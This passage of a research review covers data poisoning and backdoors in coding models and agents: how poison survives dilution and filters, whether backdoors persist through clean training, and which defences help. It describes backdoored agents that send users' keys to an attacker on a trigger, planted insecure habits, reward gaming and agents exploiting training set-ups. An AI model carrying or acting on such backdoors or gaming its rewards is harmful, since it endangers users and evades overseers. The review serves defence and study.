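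Mixing clean data with poisoned data does not always dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to requests that all contained the same name. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, written without the German instruction and in response to requests that lacked the name, the model answered in German 72.0 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the name.

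Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists supplied a contrast. When every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data links the planted behaviour to the trigger in particular. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data, and the effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In *Poison with Style*, by contrast, about 100,000 samples of ordinary code left the poison with no effect.

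### Whether the poison reaches the model

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker's text would first have to get through the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text an outsider adds to the web would get through. They simulated the process using the published filters of one open training set, without posting anything.

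About 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant text would have ended up in the data. The filters let through 5.5 per cent of the planted text that reached them and 7.2 per cent of comparable ordinary text, so they were discarding low-quality pages in general rather than detecting an attack. Graf and colleagues still consider the risk practical because an attacker can make many attempts.

The estimate doesn't apply directly to repositories, which go through other filters, but it shows that the amount of poison an attacker publishes may be hundreds of times the amount a model is trained on. Hu and colleagues' doses refer only to the amount trained on.

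### What clean training removes

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, popularised the idea that a backdoor can outlast safety training. They trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt stated a particular year, and the behaviour survived later safety training. In one set-up, the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise, or a side effect of the models' improved skill.

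*Sleeper Agents* deals more directly with insecure code than the experiments with gibberish or German do, but its attacker had much more control. The researchers planted the behaviour by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. This resembles an attack by someone who publishes a corrupted model rather than someone whose files are scraped for training data.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested the weaker attacker, who can poison only the pretraining data. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned and preference-tuned the models on clean data. Three of the four planted behaviours still had a measurable effect afterwards: writing gibberish, repeating a confidential prompt, and favouring a particular product or false claim. The fourth, answering harmful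 requests, did not persist.

The failed attack was the one that safety training directly counters. Souly and colleagues saw something similar with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30 per cent.

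A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose training examples as well as one who does. Roesner and Kohno's self-modifying agents posed the same problem. Reinforcement learning also can't penalise a backdoor whose trigger never appears during training, as with the clean tasks that Boisvert and colleagues used.

Fine-tuning on similar but clean work can still weaken a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues showed this with software-engineering agents, in the later test closest to Hu and colleagues' study. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the attacker supplies a corrupted model. When the agent read code containing a certain comment, it would try to send the user's stored passwords and keys to the attacker.

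The developer then fine-tuned the model on successful SWE-smith trajectories and trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,600 SWE-Gym tasks. The model was given one try at continuing each of 100 unfinished trajectories containing the trigger, and the table shows how many led to the attacker's command.

| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
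| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor from all three models, and reinforcement learning did not detectably reduce it further. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the session, the rate at which the 30-billion-parameter model issued the command rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues could not explain the rise, which may be due to chance because the test had only 100 cases. No model issued the command without the trigger.

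The test of reinforcement learning was mild, lasting 150 steps and teaching the models very little. The share of tasks solved in SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark, rose from 6.7 to 9.0 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 5.3 to 4.7 per cent for the largest model. The largest model had solved 33.7 per cent before the attacker changed it, and a developer would surely notice a loss that large. Longer training that substantially improved the agent might change the backdoor more. On the other hand, the attacker had made no special effort to preserve the backdoor in this test.

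Other results vary just as widely. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the backdoor in a poisoned reasoning model with 14 billion parameters had a success rate of 81 per cent before further clean fine-tuning and 80 per cent after. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many backdoors in agents that use software tools and found that later fine-tuning erased some, weakened others and left others in place. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will survive clean training.

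### Larger models and general habits

Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with size for both triggers and showed no sign of levelling off. But they tested only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about models hundreds of times bigger. Results from individual runs also overlapped across sizes. With ordinary text, the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent on the "at least once" measure.

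*Sleeper Agents* supports the expectation, since backdoors in that study were harder to remove from larger models. Zhan and colleagues' results show no steady trend with model size, though their largest model came from a different family and had lost most of its skill. Souly and colleagues found that large models were about as easy to poison as small ones, but did not measure whether the gibberish backdoor lasted through later training.

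For a behaviour without a trigger, the trend was the opposite. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one of two competing companies in models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Pretraining on data with 0.1 per cent poison raised this share by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. Of that increase, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest after clean fine-tuning.

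These models were small too, and the test covered only three pairs of companies. Zhang and colleagues (2024), using different fine-tuning data, found that planted preferences persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Still, Graf and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that general habits follow the same trend as triggered commands.

Later training could weaken a general habit, such as leaving out certificate checks, if the reward took security into account, because the habit would show up during ordinary tasks. The same reward would not affect a planted command whose trigger never appeared in those tasks.

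Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, and they say nobody knows whether subtler behaviour, such as inserting vulnerabilities suited to each project an agent edits, would last as well. Leaving out a security check falls between the two, because the idea is always the same but the code differs from one program to the next. A package name is closer to the fixed command because it is also a fixed string, but they did not test one.

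The researchers also skipped midtraining and list its effect as an open question. Midtraining could weaken a backdoor by adding clean examples of the same kind of work, or it could be another stage at which poisoned repositories enter the training data.

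## Checks before, during and after training

Training on clean data removes only some planted behaviour, so developers need other defences. They can add these when they collect training data, in the containers where agents practise, in the reward, when an agent or user installs a package, and after training. Many of these measures help against either weakened security checks or attacker-controlled packages, but not both.

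### Knowing where the material came from

In guidance on AI data security, NSA, CISA, FBI and partners (2025) advise developers to record where their training data came from and every change to it. (The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision cryptographically, and the record should only allow additions, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. Before a training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and abandon the run if the check fails.

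Part of this advice addresses a known weakness of large web datasets, some of which are lists of web addresses. Whoever takes over an expired address controls what later users download from it. The agencies estimate that poisoning a dataset this way would often cost about $1,000. They recommend that curators publish a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, with each address so that users can discard any file that no longer matches.

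Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents, so a developer who pins a project to one commit will get the same files next year, whatever the owner does in the meantime. Pinning takes little effort and protects against both insecure code and changed dependency lists, but only if the attacker acts after the developer has chosen the commit. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and partners including the NSA, likewise warns that hashes can confirm that data matches what the source published but can't detect changes made before publication. Hash checks would therefore not detect poisoning by a repository's own owner.

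Records of where training data came from are more useful after someone discovers a problem. If one account turns out to have been submitting insecure changes to several projects, a developer with good records can list every dataset, training task and model that used those changes, which they might otherwise have to guess. Keeping these records mostly takes storage and discipline, but it gets harder when a company builds on other groups' datasets and has to rely on their records too.

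The supply-chain guide, which CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* dates to March 2026, also recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until automated scans have cleared it. This is sensible protection against malware in a download, but its protection against poisoning depends on the scanner, and the disguised code in the CodeBreaker experiments got past several scanners. NCSC-NZ and its partners report that attackers already poison AI training data, but their section on data names no incident. Neither guide measures how much its recommendations reduce the success of an attack.

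Reviewing changes to security-relevant code is more work. Pretraining data contains too much code to review this way, but collections of rewarded tasks are much smaller. A program could pick out the tasks whose reference fix changes certificate checks, login code, access rights or dependency lists, and send only those to a person. If one in twenty of SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks were picked out, the reviewer would have about 1,070 changes to read, which a company training a large model could easily pay for.

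The same review could cover recorded trajectories. It would have had a good chance of catching the OAuth patch in SWE-smith's training data, since that patch visibly removed two checks. It would do worse on new code that never had a check, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. There appears to be no published test of such review on training data. The nearest evidence is Bai and colleagues' study, in which reviewing agents rarely caught the flaws in other agents' code.

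### Closing the container

The most recent official advice on training environments is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October. The agencies recommend giving agents access only to what a task requires, using disposable infrastructure, limiting network access to an approved list of destinations where possible, and routing any remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. They also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up often, as the agents at Xiaomi and DeepSeek did.

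These practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them for agents that exceed their instructions on their own. The agencies do not treat actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as control incidents in the main sense. The controls would still hinder an attacker, since an agent that can't reach a live registry can't install a package that someone uploaded to it that morning.

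A closed network does nothing about weakened checks, because an agent needs no connection to delete a safeguard.

A carelessly configured gateway could itself teach a model to skip certificate verification. To inspect encrypted traffic, a gateway usually presents its own certificate in place of the real server's. If the container does not trust that certificate, code that verifies certificates will fail, while code that skips verification will work. Roesner and Kohno deliberately created similar conditions to teach agents to disable the check. Installing the gateway's certificate in every container prevents this, and the setup is worth testing before training starts.

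Agents still need packages, which their containers can install from a frozen mirror, a private copy of part of a registry fixed at a certain date. If an attacker replaces a package or registers a new name after that date, the change doesn't reach the containers. A frozen mirror also makes results easier to reproduce. But it will include any malicious package that was already in the copied part of the registry, so the developer has to check the copy or include only well-known packages. Agents also practise with ageing software, because they can't install anything published after the mirror was made. No published study appears to measure how much a frozen mirror reduces the risk, though given how it works, it almost certainly blocks later changes.

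Removing later Git history is meant to stop agents from copying the published fix, so it does not directly address either risk. It has some indirect value when the task itself is poisoned and the reference fix may be insecure. One round of cleaning is rarely enough, as Xiaomi's repeated searches for leaks showed.

### Putting security into the reward

In the file-name example, the careless fix, which deleted the safeguard, had the same advantage as the sound fix, 1.73. Adding a test that requests a file outside the folder would make the careless fix fail, leaving one success in eight attempts. The sound fix's advantage would rise to 2.65 and the careless fix's would fall to −0.38, so training would discourage deleting the safeguard.

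A test like this is hard to fool with unusual-looking code because it checks what the code does. But someone has to think of the weakness before writing the test, and the test must accept every sound fix. Rajan's repairs worked only when each new test had to reject a known wrong patch and accept the reference fix.

Alternatively, a scanner or another model can give each attempt a general security score, which becomes part of the reward. This covers more types of weakness with less work per task, but the reward is only as reliable as the scanner or model.

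Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a method called SecCoderX in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They considered ordinary static analysis too slow and too limited to check code during training, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether code contains a given type of weakness. They had another language model write about 24,000 programming requests, each likely to provoke one of 24 types of weakness, and used the judge to reward a coding model for secure answers.

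A judge alone would be easy to game, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues did not run tests during training. Instead, they compared each answer's length and structure with what the original model wrote for the same request:

r = r_format + r_security + r_length + r_security × r_length × (1 + r_structure)

Here r_format is 1 if the code is in the expected format, and r_security is 2 if the judge finds the code secure and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the answer is between 30 per cent shorter and 50 per cent longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 per cent shorter, and −2 otherwise. Structural similarity ranges from 0 to 1.

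A secure answer of similar length with a structure score of 0.8 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8, or 7.6. An insecure answer of similar length gets 2. An empty answer in the right format, with no structural similarity, gets 1 + 2 − 2 − 4, or −3, which is less than the insecure answer gets. The formula therefore prevents the easiest way to game the reward, which is to write nothing, but it also rewards code for resembling the original, and that is only a rough measure of whether the code works.

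For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of secure answers rose from 47.6 to 54.0 per cent, averaged over two benchmarks, while its score for functional correctness fell from 57.3 to 56.3. Wu and colleagues combine the two in an "effective safety rate", which counts working answers only if they are also secure, and this rose from 32.5 to 35.8 per cent. The improvement of about 10 per cent given in the abstract is relative to the starting rate. Across the three models tested, the rate rose by between 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

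The gains look smaller still on CWEval, which runs tests to check whether the code works. Its combined score rose by 1.4 points for this model and fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama, an older model of the same size. The other benchmark instead used a language model to judge whether the code worked.

Even a small gain in the combined score is an achievement, because earlier methods lowered it. One of them, ProSec, would look successful if only security were measured, because it raised CodeLlama's share of secure answers on one benchmark from 64.5 to 77.0 per cent. But CodeLlama's function score on the same benchmark dropped from 36.3 to 13.9.

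The judge makes many mistakes. When told which type of weakness to look for, it found an average of 81 per cent of the vulnerable samples across four collections of labelled code, and about four in ten of its warnings were false. A developer looking for poisoned repository tasks usually won't know which weakness to expect. Without that information, the judge found 79 per cent, and slightly more of its warnings were false. Code with any kind of flaw that the judge regularly misses would also earn the full security reward, so training could make that flaw more common.

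*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRCode, a method meant to make the reward signal more precise by rewarding individual tokens as well as the whole answer. A "teacher" model marks the tokens that implement a protection, such as a check on the size of an input, and each marked token receives a small fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it sets a penalty, which the method divides equally among all the tokens in the answer.

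They first fine-tuned the models to find and repair vulnerabilities, then applied the token rewards. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder improved from 28.9 to 38.5 per cent on CWEval's C and C++ tasks, where code must be both correct and secure. On CodeLMSec, which measures only security, it rose from 75.9 to 88.7 per cent. The model also improved at ordinary programming, from 65.9 to 69.5 per cent on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval.

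Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the training can be only as good as the teacher's knowledge of security. The bonus is larger for answers with more marked tokens, so a model could gain by adding checks that clutter the code without making it safer.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used a plainer formula with a small model, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters:

R = 0.6 × R_function + 0.4 × R_security

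The security part of the reward comes from Bandit, which scans Python code for security flaws. The function part gives partial credit, with 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for a program that runs, 0.6 for one that prints something, and the rest for passing tests. Partial credit was added because the model so rarely passed a test that it had almost nothing to learn from.

After training, one of 20 test programs passed at least one test, compared with none before. Bandit found nothing wrong with any program from any version of the model, so the evaluation can't show whether the security term helped. A clean scan can mean little, since more than half of the fine-tuned model's programs before reinforcement learning were not valid Python and still counted as clean.

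The weights also determine whether working but insecure code earns more than safe code that fails. Under this formula, a program that prints a wrong answer and passes the scan earns 0.76, while a fully correct program with the worst possible security score earns 0.60. Shifting the weights towards function would reverse that order.

| | Wu and colleagues | Quan and colleagues | Sijwali and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|
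| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion, after fine-tuning |
| Security | 47.6% to 54.0%, two benchmarks | 75.9% to 88.7%, CodeLMSec | 100% before and after, Bandit |
| Function | 57.3% to 56.3%, same benchmarks | 65.9% to 69.5%, HumanEval Pro | 0% to 5% passed at least one test |
| Both together | 32.5% to 35.8% | 28.9% to 38.5%, C and C++ tasks in CWEval | Not measured |

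All three groups trained on short, self-contained requests, and none included poisoned data. Unlike those requests, a poisoned repository task may have tests that accept only insecure code. With a weighted sum, an insecure attempt that passes the tests could still earn more reward than a secure one that fails. If the developer instead requires each attempt to pass both the functional tests and the security check, no attempt earns any reward and the model learns nothing from the task. The Qwen Team used this kind of requirement for its security exercises. Roesner and Kohno's added security reviewer at first approved an insecure change that raised the score, which is another reason to avoid a trade-off between security and functionality.

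### Limiting what can be installed

A security score for code does not protect against attacker-controlled packages, because a program that installs one can be sound in every other respect. The simplest protection is to make sure that the package exists. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model is still writing the package's name.

Their program checks the model's output for a command that installs Python packages. When one appears, the program compares the package name so far with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI before the model picks each new token, and gives zero probability to any token that could not lead to a listed name. If the list held only "flask" and "flake8", a model that had written "fla" could continue only with "sk" or "ke8", and could end the name only once it was complete.

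Liu and colleagues tested five open models with between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters. The program reduced the share of the models' recommended packages that did not exist from between 3.3 and 8.4 per cent to zero. That result follows from the design, since the study counted a name as invented if it was missing from the same list the program used. The other remedies they tried all left some invented names, and giving the models real package names to consult made one model slightly worse.

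The program also slowed answers by only 7 to 28 per cent, or about 0.06 to 0.6 seconds. HumanEval scores did not change, as one would expect from exercises that don't involve installing anything. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder to avoid invented packages, which cut its rate of inventing them from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent but lowered its HumanEval score from 72.6 to 45.7.

So far the method covers only installation commands in a chat. Agents also add packages through configuration and build files, a case Liu and colleagues leave to future work. Because the method forces the model to use a real package name, a model that was about to invent a package may instead recommend a real one that does something else, and the user won't see an error message.

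An existence check also fails once an attacker has registered the name, because the registry then lists it like any other. Liu and colleagues suggest updating their list regularly to include new packages, but each update would also add any names attackers had registered since the last one.

Raj and Sahu built a detector that rejects a package name if PyPI has no such package. If the package exists, a classifier uses ten features, eight taken from the name and two from the package's registry entry. The two registry features, the number of listed maintainers and whether there is a link to GitHub, account for 82 per cent of the classifier's decisions by one standard measure. A one-line rule that flags packages with no listed maintainers and no GitHub link did just as well.

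The reported accuracy is close to perfect, but the test sets contained only two to twelve invented packages per model. Raj and Sahu also warn that the detector may flag genuine new packages for months, and that PyPI's public data often lists no maintainers even for real projects. More seriously, a package's publisher supplies much of this data, so an attacker could make an entry look respectable. Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against such attempts.

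In a trial with 300 requests, a larger model took over when both of the first model's attempts failed. It produced an unflagged answer in only 14 of the 85 cases it received, and the system as a whole ended with an unflagged answer for 76 per cent of requests. The larger model belonged to the same family as the first and often produced the same made-up names, so an unrelated model would probably be more useful as a backup.

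A company can avoid having to judge unknown packages by keeping a list of those its agents may install. Any other installation fails or goes to a person for a decision. Liu and colleagues' program accepts such a list in place of the PyPI index, so it could check whether a package is approved instead of whether it exists. An attacker who registers an invented name gains nothing, because nobody has approved it. The company has to maintain the list and handle requests for additions. It also remains exposed if someone takes over a package already on the list, unless it pins the approved versions.

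A waiting period is less work. The installation tool blocks any package or new version published within the last few days or weeks, which gives registries and security companies time to find malware. This helps only if somebody finds the malware in that time, and an attacker can wait until the period ends. Urgent security updates need an exception. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well waiting periods work against slopsquatting. Raj and Sahu list package age only as a feature to try in future.

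### Testing the finished model

None of the earlier checks is complete, so the developer should also test whether training changed the model's habits. A practical way is to give the model the same neutral tasks before and after each training stage. These are ordinary requests that require a security decision but don't mention security, like Roesner and Kohno's requests to fetch data from public sites. The developer counts how often each version of the model leaves out the security check. The developer also records which packages each version chooses and looks for any that are chosen more often after training.

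In Quan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised a Qwen model's score for correct and secure C and C++ code from 28.9 to 32.7 per cent. When they then applied reinforcement learning without the token rewards, the score fell to 30.8 per cent, and both of their other security measures dropped by two points. A developer who compared only the first and last versions would have seen a modest improvement and missed the later drop. The score fell only slightly, though. Scores in this comparison move in steps of about 1.9 points, which suggests that a single task out of 52 made the difference.

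Detecting a small change takes many test tasks. If a model leaves out a check in 3 per cent of tasks and training raises that to 5 per cent, the developer needs about 1,500 tasks per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance. Roesner and Kohno needed far fewer because the change in their agents was so large. The tasks should also vary in wording, since a habit may depend on a cue such as a mention of HTTPS.

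If a rate rises, the comparison shows which stage to examine but not which material. NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest training several models on different parts of the data and looking for one that behaves differently. That would be far too expensive for pretraining, but it might be affordable for a set of fine-tuning examples or rewarded tasks. Each part should contain plenty of ordinary data, because Clarke and colleagues found that poison can go unnoticed without it.

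Testing on neutral tasks would probably not have exposed the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents. To find such a backdoor, the developer needs a method that looks for it directly.

The US intelligence programme on trojans spent several years on this problem, mostly studying models that were already trained. Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches Reese and colleagues describe, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has comparable models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

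Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Methods developed for one type of AI often failed on another, and adapting them took considerable work.

Reese and colleagues are far more pessimistic about large language models. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because a trigger can be almost any text, or even an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. A coding model's trigger may also be as ordinary as a formatting style, and searching for triggers can't detect a general insecure habit because it doesn't have one.

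Even after a developer finds a backdoor, removing it completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Existing methods can weaken a backdoor, but the developer can't be certain that nothing remains. A developer with good records may be safer retraining from a version that predates the suspect material, although this could be very expensive.

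| Defence | Risk addressed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Both, mainly by tracing bad material after someone finds it | Official advice; no measured effect on poisoning |
| Pinned snapshots and hashes | Both, if the attacker acts after the pin | Sound in principle; no protection against earlier changes |
| Review of security-relevant changes | Weakened checks; new dependencies if the review includes them | No direct test |
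| No open network | Attacker packages during training | Official advice; company results concern copied answers |
| Frozen package mirror | Attacker packages added or changed later | Sound in principle; not measured |
| Removal of later Git history | Neither directly; prevents copied fixes | Good for copying only |
| Security tests in the reward | Weakened checks | Good at rejecting known flaws; effect on agents' habits not measured |
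| Security score in the reward | Weakened checks | Modest gains in models of up to 7 billion parameters; no poisoned tasks |
| Decoding limited to known packages | Invented names that nobody has registered | Strong for Python installation commands; none for registered names |
| Package metadata | Suspicious packages that exist | Weak; small tests, none with faked metadata |
| Approved list | Attacker packages outside the list | Strong in principle; no field measurement |
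| Waiting period | Newly published attacker packages | Not measured |
| Comparison before and after each stage | General habits of both kinds | Good for large changes; poor for backdoors |
| Backdoor detection in the finished model | Triggered behaviour of both kinds | Some success on smaller models; poor for large language models |
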